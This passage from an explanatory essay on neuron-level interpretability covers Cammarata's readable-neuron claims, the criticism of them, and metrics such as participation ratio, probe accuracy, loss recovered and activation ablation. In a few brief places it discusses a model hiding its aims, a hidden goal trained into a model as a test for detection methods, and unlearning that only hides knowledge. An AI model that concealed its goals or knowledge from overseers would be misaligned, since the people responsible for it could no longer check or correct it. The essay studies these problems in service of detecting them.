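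The new description is shorter than the old one and makes riskier predictions. If it is right, a plain V on a blank background should activate the neuron and a round-faced cat should not. The old description gives no reason to expect either result. But V shapes are easy to find in photographs when someone is looking for them, so testing the new description also requires counting the V shapes that leave the neuron inactive.

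The second famous example was a circuit in *Zoom In*, where a car detector's signal seemed to spread into several dog detectors in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, his team used AI agents to trace the signal and cut connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to anything that faces the camera and has matching left and right sides, including a car seen from the front. The signal then continues to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

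If this is correct, superposition loses its best-known example. Cammarata adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right shape. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many researchers stopped studying circuits of single neurons after they accepted superposition.

### Retraining InceptionV1

The last layer of InceptionV1 was the hardest part of the network to interpret, and Cammarata and his colleagues could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. He blames the architecture, which he thinks made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made the result look even less coherent. When he retrained the network using methods developed since 2014 to help deep layers learn better, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He describes the retrained network as the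 first non-trivial neural network that he feels he mostly understands.

This result is strong evidence against one version of the older view, that a network of this size trained on these photographs must mix unrelated things. It is less informative about language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and its last layer has 1,024 neurons, enough for about one per category. No layer of a language model has such a short, tidy list of things to represent. The retrained network is also a different network, so its legible neurons do not show what the illegible ones in the original were doing.

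Cammarata partly answers the second point. He also retrained the original architecture, which still produced messy late layers, and tracked the least legible neurons he could find as they developed. He reports that they expanded into reasonably related functions instead of taking on unrelated ones.

### Recursive generalization

He calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function, adds related ones, then adds functions related to those. One language-model neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

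Superposition also predicts neurons with several functions, but it implies that the combination is arbitrary. Many other combinations would have worked nearly as well, so you can infer almost nothing about the rest of a neuron's functions from knowing one. Under recursive generalization, a path should connect the functions, the steps along it should appear in order during training, and the neuron should still respond to the intermediate cases.

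The two hypotheses also differ on what happens when a network has too few neurons. Leiphone describes a test in which Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Signals in this architecture cannot bypass the layer, so they all had to pass through those ten neurons. The neurons remained interpretable but became broader. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten curve detectors, and two neurons for circles replaced a larger set.

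This is good evidence for recursive generalization in that layer, though the test was fairly easy. Superposition works only for sparse features, and when features were common, the toy model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. Curves occur in nearly every photograph, so the superposition hypothesis does not clearly predict an arbitrary mixture there. Rarer concepts in a late layer would make a harder test. Cammarata came closer to such a test by training versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found all of them broadly legible. A single car neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions but split into neurons for specific cars in the larger ones.

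*David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), a reader's summary of the essay, mentions as further evidence that when Cammarata's team applied sparse autoencoders, the learned features were mostly copies of existing neurons. One would expect this if the neurons were already the right units.

The main weakness of recursive generalization is that a determined reader can find a path between almost any two things. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow objects and round ones, then to dogs standing in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Every step is plausible, but that many steps could probably connect rapeseed to most other things in a photograph. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires checking the training record to see whether the steps occurred in that order. It would also help to know how often people find an equally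 plausible path between two things chosen at random.

Even a true history has limited use for someone monitoring the network. If the rapeseed neuron activates moderately on a new photograph, its history explains why both flowers and broccoli are possible, but not which one the photograph shows. To find out, the person monitoring has to look at other neurons, and therefore at how neurons combine.

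### Hunch, hype or breakthrough

Leiphone reported that an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon called the essay an important moment in the history of science and thought that alignment could now become a normal science. OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

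Several specialists were much less enthusiastic. MIT Technology Review collected their reactions, which the news site Newsroom America paraphrased in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also objected that Cammarata was using the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. He worried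 that the post would give the public an unrealistic view of the field.

"Hunch" was a harsh word for the work on vision, which included retrained networks and ablations. It was fairer for the work on language models, where the October essay offered preliminary audits and left the details to a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November. Potts's other point does not depend on the quality of the audits. From the standpoint of causal abstraction, a theory he has helped to develop, the hard part is showing how the labelled pieces produce the output.

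Cammarata conceded some of this in his interview with MIT Technology Review. He agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, said he did not have a full solution, and accepted that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

### How both 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can be right

Hilton's figure is about nine thousand times smaller than Cammarata's for broadly similar systems, probably because they were counting different things. Cammarata counted neuron poles that an auditor could label, while Hilton seems to have meant the share of the computation that anybody can explain. This reading is an inference, because Newsroom America gives Hilton's figure only as a share of "inner workings", with no unit.

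Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. Labelling 90 per cent of the poles takes about 2.9 million short descriptions. The model has about 32.8 billion parameters, so if each label explained only one parameter, all the labels together would explain 0.009 per cent of the model.

There is no sign that Hilton calculated his figure this way, and the assumption is much too strict, because a good label explains more than one weight. Each neuron in this model has 10,240 input weights, which determine when it is active, and 5,120 output weights, which determine what it does to the residual stream. If we assume, very generously, that a label describing when a neuron is active explains all its input weights, then labels for 90 per cent of the neurons would cover about 46 per cent of the model's parameters. The same labels could therefore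 cover 0.009 per cent or 46 per cent of the model, depending on how many weights each label is assumed to explain.

The generous assumption is hard to defend, since accurate labels were not enough to tell even the XOR network from the OR and AND networks. In Qwen3-32B, any neuron can influence any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, and there are about 1.3 trillion such pairs. Most of these influences are presumably negligible, but we can't tell from a list of labels which ones matter. Labels for MLP neurons also leave out the attention heads.

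The more neurons a behaviour needs, the less likely it is that all of them have good labels, even if most neurons do. If a behaviour depends on ten poles, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of having one main job, the chance that all ten do is 35 per cent. Counting poles with two related jobs as well raises it to 74 per cent. Shone and Dunlap found that behaviours often do depend on many neurons, since they usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, which favours Cammarata's claim because it means a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

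The main percentages in the dispute are shares of different things:

| Figure | What it is a share of | System |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | Neurons that OpenAI's 2023 project could explain, by its most generous measure | An older language model |
| About 90% | Neuron poles with one main job, according to Cammarata | Qwen3-32B |
| 99–100% | Last-layer neurons that Cammarata found easy to interpret | InceptionV1 with a newer architecture |
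| About 1% or less | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, according to Shone and Dunlap | Language models |
| Under 0.01% | "Inner workings" that researchers understand, according to Hilton | Top models |

If this reading of Hilton is correct, the two numbers are compatible, but he and Cammarata still disagree. Cammarata writes that we can now "understand most neurons" in very large models, and he expects the step from neurons to whole networks to be much easier than people feared. Someone who thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in that step can accept every label in the audit and still say we understand almost nothing.

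### Should anyone try to understand the whole network?

Interpretability researchers had been arguing about their aims for almost a year before the essay came out. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had given up on ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a network's complete algorithm, and turned to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They would work on problems that suited their skills and had to be solved for the arrival of artificial general intelligence to go well, and they would measure progress by experiment.

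They had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They also thought that interpretability researchers could easily fool themselves, because an explanation can be elegant and convincing without helping anyone do anything. Testing methods on a concrete task guards against this. For example, if researchers have trained a hidden goal into a model, they can check whether an interpretability method helps someone find it. A pragmatic researcher uses a simpler method if it finds the goal faster.

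Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious programme that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared it to using a debugger, which lets a programmer pause a running program and look inside it. Programmers without one print out a few values and guess the rest, and they may never notice which of their assumptions are wrong. He thought looking inside a model would matter most when its behaviour is not enough to judge it by, as when a model acts well only because it is hiding its aims. He also argued that future systems may differ a great deal from current ones, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to fail with some warning, if people know why it worked before.

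Ambitious researchers reasonably worry that a method that does well on this year's tasks may fail on a system that behaves differently, and pragmatic researchers reasonably worry that a complete understanding of today's networks may arrive too late to be useful. Cammarata's essay is mainly relevant to the second worry. If neurons are already the right units, researchers don't have to train a second model before they can study the first, so the ambitious programme would take less work. Africa reads the essay this way too, but calls its most optimistic version highly speculative. Pragmatic researchers still want to know what the neurons are useful for, which helps explain why Nanda could find the essay interesting without changing his mind about the field.

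In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran that kind of test by using single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. A company with plenty of labelled examples therefore has little reason to use neurons as detectors, though they could be useful for detecting a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet.

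Neurons were more useful for studying "unlearning", which means training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had been trained to forget material on cyberattacks. The models scored worse on questions about it, but most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. This was the kind of practical safety problem that Nanda and his colleagues want to work on, and judging the models by their behaviour led to the wrong conclusion, as Gao had argued.

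## What numbers computed from activations can and cannot show

Someone has to decide what a neuron is for before it can count towards a figure like Cammarata's 90 per cent, but many other numbers in interpretability papers need no such decision. A researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, records the activations, and puts them into a formula that measures, for example, how many neurons are active or how many directions the activations vary in. Such a number is an activation summary. It doesn't specify an algorithm, but a striking value can easily look like evidence about one.

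The XOR network from the first section is small enough to work out its summaries by hand. Its hidden activations (h1, h2) are (0, 0) when both inputs are off, (1, 0) when exactly one is on, and (2, 1) when both are on.

### Counting active neurons

The simplest summary is the share of active units. For N neurons and M inputs, it is:

share active = (number of non-zero activations) / (N × M)

In the XOR network, four of the eight activations are non-zero, so the share is 50 per cent. For sparse autoencoders, researchers usually report the average number of features active on an input, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls L0.

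A low share of active neurons is attractive because it leaves fewer parts to look at on any one input. But a neuron counts as active even if nothing later in the network uses it. If we give the XOR network a third hidden neuron that is always 1 and has an output weight of 0, the share rises to 67 per cent and the outputs stay the same.

In language models too, part of the weights can respond strongly to a token without mattering for the output, because other parts suppress its effect later. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use, and trained a network to estimate which pieces mattered for the output on each token. On average, 205 did, or 2.1 per cent. The researchers expected more pieces to respond than to matter, so they kept these two meanings of "active"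 separate.

Many current models also have neurons that are almost never exactly zero, so researchers must choose a cutoff for counting a neuron as active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) kept roughly the 50 largest activations in a layer. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, this rule fixes the active share at about 0.5 per cent on every token, whatever the model is doing.

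### Entropy

Entropy measures how varied the activation patterns are. If pattern i occurs on a share pᵢ of the inputs, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ

The XOR network has three hidden patterns, with shares of ¼, ½ and ¼, so the entropy of the patterns is 1.5 bits. The four equally likely inputs carry 2 bits, so the hidden layer loses half a bit.

The entropy doesn't show which information is missing. The other XOR network, whose neurons detect "only the first input is on" and "only the second input is on", also has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Its hidden layer has the same activations when both inputs are off as when both are on, while the original has the same activations whichever single input is on. OR can therefore be computed from the original hidden layer but not from this one.

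For activations that can take any value, the entropy also depends on how finely the researcher bins them. If a neuron's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten equal bins give 3.3 bits and a hundred give 6.6.

### The participation ratio

A layer with 1,000 neurons may vary in far fewer than 1,000 independent directions. To count them, researchers start with the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron's activation varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions in which the activations are uncorrelated. The participation ratio is:

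PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer count of the non-zero eigenvalues, since an ordinary count would give a tiny eigenvalue the same weight as a large one. The XOR network has eigenvalues of about 0.639 and 0.049, so its participation ratio is 1.15, which means the two neurons vary almost along a single line. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) gives a formula that avoids computing the eigenvalues, Tr(Σ)²/Tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

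The result depends on details that papers can easily leave out. If each neuron's average is not subtracted first, the XOR network's ratio is 1.09. Before ReLU, its two neurons are perfectly correlated, so the ratio is exactly 1. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) likewise reports different dimensions for the inputs and outputs of non-linear units.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes two further biases in estimates from real data. Noise adds a little variance in every direction, which raises the participation ratio. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons carries one signal with a variance of 10, and each direction has noise with a variance of 0.1. The signal has one dimension, but the participation ratio is about 108. Small samples lower the ratio, which can never exceed 100 with 101 inputs, however many directions the network uses. *Through the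 Looking Glass* removes the effect of noise by splitting the data in half and measuring only the variation that the halves share. Anyone comparing the participation ratios of two models, including the reasoning models discussed later, needs to know whether the noise and sample sizes were similar.

### The same activations in a different network

The XOR network becomes the OR network from the first section if its readout, the final step that combines its hidden neurons, changes from h1 − 2·h2 to h1 − h2. The hidden activations stay the same, so every number computed from them is the same for both networks.

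| | XOR (h1 − 2·h2) | OR (h1 − h2) | XOR with the other two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share active | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Entropy | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Participation ratio | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.8 |

The first two networks compute different functions but have identical summaries. The first and third compute the same function, but two of their three summaries differ. If we multiply the input weights of one neuron in the third network by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the outputs stay the same, but even the participation ratio changes, falling from 1.8 to 1.02.

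No summary of a network's hidden activations can determine how later parts of the network use them. Let h(x) be the hidden activations on an input x, and let g be the function that the rest of the network applies to them, so that the output is g(h(x)). The summary depends only on h, so its value stays the same if we replace g with any other function.

Recording the output as well would distinguish XOR from OR, but it still wouldn't show how the network computes its output. Suppose the XOR network has two copies of h2, and its readout uses only the first copy. Another network has the same hidden neurons, but its readout uses only the second copy. The two networks have identical activations and outputs. Ablating the first copy changes the outputs of the first network but not those of the other.

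Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a general version of this point for two-layer linear networks, where the same hidden activations can support different functions and the same function can arise from different hidden activations. They also altered the weights of a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

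Activations in ordinary networks may still reveal a good deal about the task if training favours networks that resist noise in their weights. Braun and colleagues found that the linear networks most resistant to such noise all had the same pattern of similarities between their activations for different inputs, and that the task's training data determined this pattern. Robustness to noise in the inputs did not have this effect, and neither did good performance on new data. A researcher who wants to infer a network's function from its activations therefore needs some reason to think that training produced a network whose activations reflect the task.

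### Probe accuracy

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. The usual linear probe computes:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The probe predicts "yes" if p is above one half. Its accuracy is the share of correct predictions, ideally on inputs not used to train it.

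High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the network extracts it. On the hidden layer of the OR network, a linear probe for XOR can reach 100 per cent accuracy by learning the readout h1 − 2·h2, although the network never computes XOR. Probes for OR and AND can also reach 100 per cent, and all three would do equally well on the XOR network.

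A good score can also be misleading when the property is rare. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detected particular two-word phrases and compared them with the features of transcoders, models that learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input using a few active features. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random example with the phrase scores higher than a random example without it. Across 1,500 phrases, neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases.

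These results are compatible because a probe with an AUC of 0.988 can still produce many false alarms. At that AUC, an example without the phrase outscores one with it about 1.2 per cent of the time. If the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, roughly 1,200 other tokens will on average score higher than the one where it occurs.

*StefanHex's Shortform* reports, from research on how language models represent truth, that the best direction for a probe may differ from the direction in which the model represents the property. Suppose two neurons represent truth along (1, 0), with strength 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. They also represent an unrelated feature along (1, 1), with a strength that varies a lot. The first neuron alone is an unreliable guide to truth because the unrelated feature also changes its activation. Subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's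 cancels the unrelated feature, so the best probe direction is (1, −1).

This probe would detect true statements perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations to make the model treat a statement as true would also change the other feature by −1 for every 2 units of truth. In this example, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements gives the correct direction, (1, 0), so it describes how the model represents truth more accurately than the probe does, even though it is a worse detector.

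### Variance explained by an autoencoder

If x̂ is a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation vector x, its variance explained, in the form that *Aligned Training* (2026) uses, is:

variance explained = 1 − (Σ‖x − x̂‖²) / (Σ‖x − μ‖²)

Here μ is the average activation vector, and the sums run over all the recorded activations. An autoencoder that always returns the average scores 0, and one that reproduces every activation exactly scores 1.

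In the XOR network, an autoencoder with a single feature can explain 93 per cent of the variance by placing every activation on the line along which the two neurons vary most. But if we put its reconstructions back into the network, the outputs become 0.59, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.38 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The loss is then 0.244, only slightly better than the 0.25 of a network that always outputs 0.5.

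The XOR readout depends almost entirely on the missing 7 per cent. With the OR readout, the same reconstructions give 0.36, 0.70, 0.70 and 1.23, still on the correct side of one half for all four inputs. An autoencoder with a given score can therefore preserve one function while destroying another.

Trained networks can also depend on directions with little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one easy and one hard, and made no mistakes on new inputs for either. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. The order of learning explained part of this gap, which narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. The participation ratio also gives little weight to low-variance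 directions. For a layer with only two features, in perpendicular directions and with variances in a ratio of ten to one, it would be 1.2, even if the network needed both features equally.

Methods can also rank differently on variance explained than on tests of a model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a simpler method that kept only the strongest neurons in a layer and applied a trained linear map to their output. The simpler method reproduced the model's predictions more accurately but explained much less of the variance. Shabalin and Piotrowski concluded that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without being relevant to what the model does.

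It's also hard to know what counts as a high score. StefanHex grouped the activations of a small language model into thousands of clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders, although better ones often exceed 90 per cent. A score of 80 per cent is therefore poor evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. An infinitely large autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate feature for every possible activation, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, but it would reveal no structure.

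*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder was left at random values. The fully trained versions explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at detecting a concept with a single feature in only 21 of 30. Full training therefore improved reconstruction more reliably than it improved the features.

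StefanHex found that two widely used software packages calculated the fraction of variance explained by dividing the error by the variance for each activation and then averaging the results. The usual formula divides the total error by the total variance. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the average and a squared error of 10, while another has 1 for both. The usual formula gives 89 per cent and the other gives 45. For the autoencoders he plotted, the two versions were roughly proportional within a layer, so rankings would usually stay the same, but he got nonsensical results when he compared his own figures with published ones that used the other formula.

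### Why "loss recovered" flatters

A more demanding test puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale between two reference points, the intact model and a model in which the researcher has set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_recon) / (L_zero − L_intact)

The score is 100 per cent if the reconstruction does no damage and 0 if it does as much damage as replacing the activations with zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the score is negative when the reconstruction does more damage than zeros.

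Loss recovered depends on more than the activations, because computing it requires running the later parts of the network on the reconstruction. It can therefore differ between XOR and OR. Setting both hidden neurons to zero gives a loss of 0.5 for XOR and 0.75 for OR. The one-feature autoencoder recovers 51 per cent of the loss for XOR and 88 per cent for OR.

But the 51 per cent is for a network that has practically stopped computing XOR. The figure looks respectable because the baseline, a network that always outputs 0, is even worse. If we instead hold both hidden neurons at their averages, the network always outputs 0.5, and against this baseline the autoencoder recovers only 2 per cent.

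Zero ablation is usually far more destructive in a language model, especially in the residual stream, which carries everything the model has computed so far. In an example from the discussion below Bushnaq's post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the intact model has a loss of 2, the model with the autoencoder has a loss of 3, and zero ablation gives a loss of 13. The loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91 per cent, but the typical probability of the correct token falls from 13.5 per cent in the intact model to 5 per cent with the autoencoder. The same autoencoder would score 80 per cent against a baseline with a loss of 7, and 50 per cent against one with a loss of 4.

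The loss recovered scale is misleading even with a sensible baseline. Early in training, a language model learns which words are common and which often follow each other, and its loss falls quickly. Later improvements in loss are much smaller, but they come from learning most of what makes a large model useful. Bushnaq points out that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5, although both change loss recovered by the same amount.

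### Converting lost performance into training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a more natural scale, the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as the model with an autoencoder inserted. Their 16-million-feature autoencoder, trained on GPT-4's activations, recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss when measured against zero ablation. But with the autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute.

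Bushnaq thought this was the best result anyone had reported and guessed that most autoencoders would score between 1 and 10 per cent, or worse. These figures were for an autoencoder at a single layer. Studying a circuit may require autoencoders at several layers, which could do more damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) used a version of this measure called "pretraining compute recovered". They found the point in training when the original model had the same loss as their decomposed model. If that point came a quarter of the way through, the score was 25 per cent. The last column below shows the loss recovered, calculated against a model that guesses uniformly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary, which has a loss of 10.83.

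| Version of the model | Loss | Compute recovered | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The three decomposed versions look almost equally good on the loss-recovered scale, but the best scores ten times as high as the worst on the compute scale. The 82.4 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from keeping every piece, which leaves nothing out of the explanation. The lower scores are more relevant to the claim that a few pieces are enough on each token.

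Bushnaq and colleagues found only one earlier result to compare with theirs, the 10 per cent from Gao and colleagues. Their method did about as well or better while decomposing the weight matrices in all the layers, although their model had only 67 million parameters. They warned that the comparison assumes both original models used their training compute about equally efficiently. Other researchers have mostly kept the old measure, loss recovered against zero ablation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *Aligned Training*, both from 2026, still report it.

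One reason is convenience, since anyone with the model and the autoencoder can calculate loss recovered, while the compute measure requires a record of the model's training or a set of comparable smaller models. Reporting the three raw losses would take no extra work and would let readers choose their own baseline. Some people who replied to Bushnaq also thought that an autoencoder could be useful even if inserting it removed most of the model's effective compute. That is reasonable for finding a few interesting features, but a drop that large undermines any claim to have explained the whole model.

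A good score on either scale would still not establish the mechanism. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, treats the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging them. Bushnaq points out that the model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly, because using them as the features leaves the activations unchanged. An autoencoder also has the advantage of receiving as input the activations it must reproduce. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) contrasts this with a transcoder, which receives only an MLP block's input and has to approximate the computation that produces the output.

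### What the summaries are good for

Most activation summaries are easy to compute. They require only one run of the model on each input in a set, and no labels except to train a probe. They also allow researchers to compare a hundred very different models on a common scale, which would be impossible if they had to reverse-engineer each one. The comparison requires using the same inputs, sample size and cutoffs for every model.

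Summaries are especially useful for finding faults. When Gao and colleagues trained large autoencoders, they counted a feature as dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens. Without precautions, up to 90 per cent of the features were dead, which wasted most of the computation. After they changed the training method, only 7 per cent were dead in their largest autoencoder. They could see both the problem and the improvement without knowing what any feature meant.

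A probe that detects harmful requests is useful for monitoring if it is accurate on the requests it will meet, even if the model doesn't use the information in the way the probe does. But without knowing why the probe works, nobody can predict when a change in the inputs will make it fail.

Summaries can also suggest which parts of a model to investigate. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the second layer used only 848 pieces, while each of the others used between 1,943 and 3,709. The second layer may do a simpler job, or the method may have failed to separate its mechanisms. The count doesn't show which explanation is correct.

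### From a summary to a mechanism

Leavitt and Morcos ask for falsifiable hypotheses, baselines, and checks that a property matters to the network's function. For an activation summary, this means saying in advance which later parts of the network use the activations, how, and how changing the activations should affect the output. Harding's test for representations requires a system to use information, not merely carry it. According to Lampinen and colleagues, many neuroscientists hold brain activity to a standard much like this one.

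An intervention can also correct a conclusion that seemed obvious from the activations. In networks trained on several cognitive tasks, researchers had found that whether neurons formed clusters for different tasks depended on the activation function. The networks without clusters seemed to lack separate parts for separate tasks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked instead for directions across many neurons. It found that disrupting some directions impaired one task while sparing another, and disrupting others had the opposite effect, so the computations were separate even though the neurons did not form separate clusters.

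For the two-neuron networks, ablating h2 with both inputs on is enough. The output changes from 0 to 2 in the XOR network, from 1 to 2 in the OR network and from 1 to 0 in the AND network.

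## Deleting weak activations to see what the model needs

Ablating one neuron was enough to tell the XOR, OR and AND networks apart because each has only two neurons. A large language model has over a million, so to find out how many matter, researchers delete most of the activations at once and measure how much worse the predictions become. They usually delete the weakest activations, assuming that a neuron with an activation near zero contributes little.

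### The keep-the-strongest test

The test has five steps:

1. Run the model on a token and record the activations in the first layer's MLP block.
2. Rank them by strength, meaning distance from zero, so that −5 ranks above 3.
3. Keep the strongest and set the rest to zero.
4. Pass the result on to the next layer and do the same there.
5. Average the loss over a large body of text and compare it with the intact model's loss.

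Suppose a layer's five neurons have activations of 4.1, −2.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. If the researcher keeps only the two strongest, the layer passes on 4.1, −2.6, 0, 0 and 0. The researcher ranks the neurons again for the next token, when two others may be strongest.

The test therefore doesn't produce a smaller model. If each neuron in a layer of 4,096 had an independent 7.8 per cent chance of being kept on each token, all but about one would be kept at least once in 100 tokens. An explanation of the model's behaviour over a page of text would need to cover nearly all the neurons.

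The ranking also depends on the scale of each neuron, which is partly arbitrary. When both inputs to the XOR network are on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so a test that keeps only the larger activation deletes h2. If we make h2 ten times as large and its output weight a tenth as large, the network's outputs stay the same, but the test deletes h1 instead. Multiplying each activation by the size of the neuron's output weights would remove this problem. By that measure both neurons score 2, and their contributions cancel to give an output of 0.

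### Goodfire's result

Tigges and colleagues ran the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In this model, the experts chosen for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Keeping only the strongest 320, or 7.8 per cent, raised the loss by 2.9 per cent.

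This is good evidence that strong activations account for most of the model's behavior on ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues also compared each neuron's activations with its own usual range, and found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The two comparisons can rank neurons differently. Suppose one neuron's activation is always between 5 and 6, while another's is normally 0 and rises to 1 when the text is about chess. In a passage about chess, the second neuron is at the top of its range, but the keep-the-strongest test still ranks it below the first.

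The 7.8 per cent excludes each layer's shared expert, which processes every token and which the test left untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. A shared expert of 512 neurons would give this figure, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18 per cent. But some of the shared expert's activations are weak and could also be deleted. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12 per cent was enough to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. The 12 per cent is the fairest of the three figures to compare with other models, because no MLP neurons were exempt from deletion.

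The 12 per cent figure is an upper limit on what the model needs. The test shows that the strongest activations are nearly enough for prediction, but the model might need fewer neurons if they were chosen in a better way.

Some of the damage may also come from setting the deleted activations to zero. Thousands of weak activations can add up to a fairly constant contribution, and later layers may rely on it. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) describes a repair that adds a few neurons with constant, learned activations. In one small model, adding one such neuron lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) to 15.43, while learning up to 16 biases directly got it no lower than 16.43. The difference between the two repairs is about 2.3 per cent of the loss, nearly as much as the whole rise that Tigges and colleagues measured, so the choice of repair can matter about as much as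 the deletion itself.

It is hard to say whether a 2.9 per cent rise is small. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, rises of 0.4 and 4.8 per cent were equivalent to losing 18 and 73 per cent of the training compute, so a 2.9 per cent rise would be equivalent to a loss between those two. The conversion may differ for a model 500 times as large, but there is no reason to assume that the equivalent loss of compute is close to 2.9 per cent.

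### Larger models need a smaller share but more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep.

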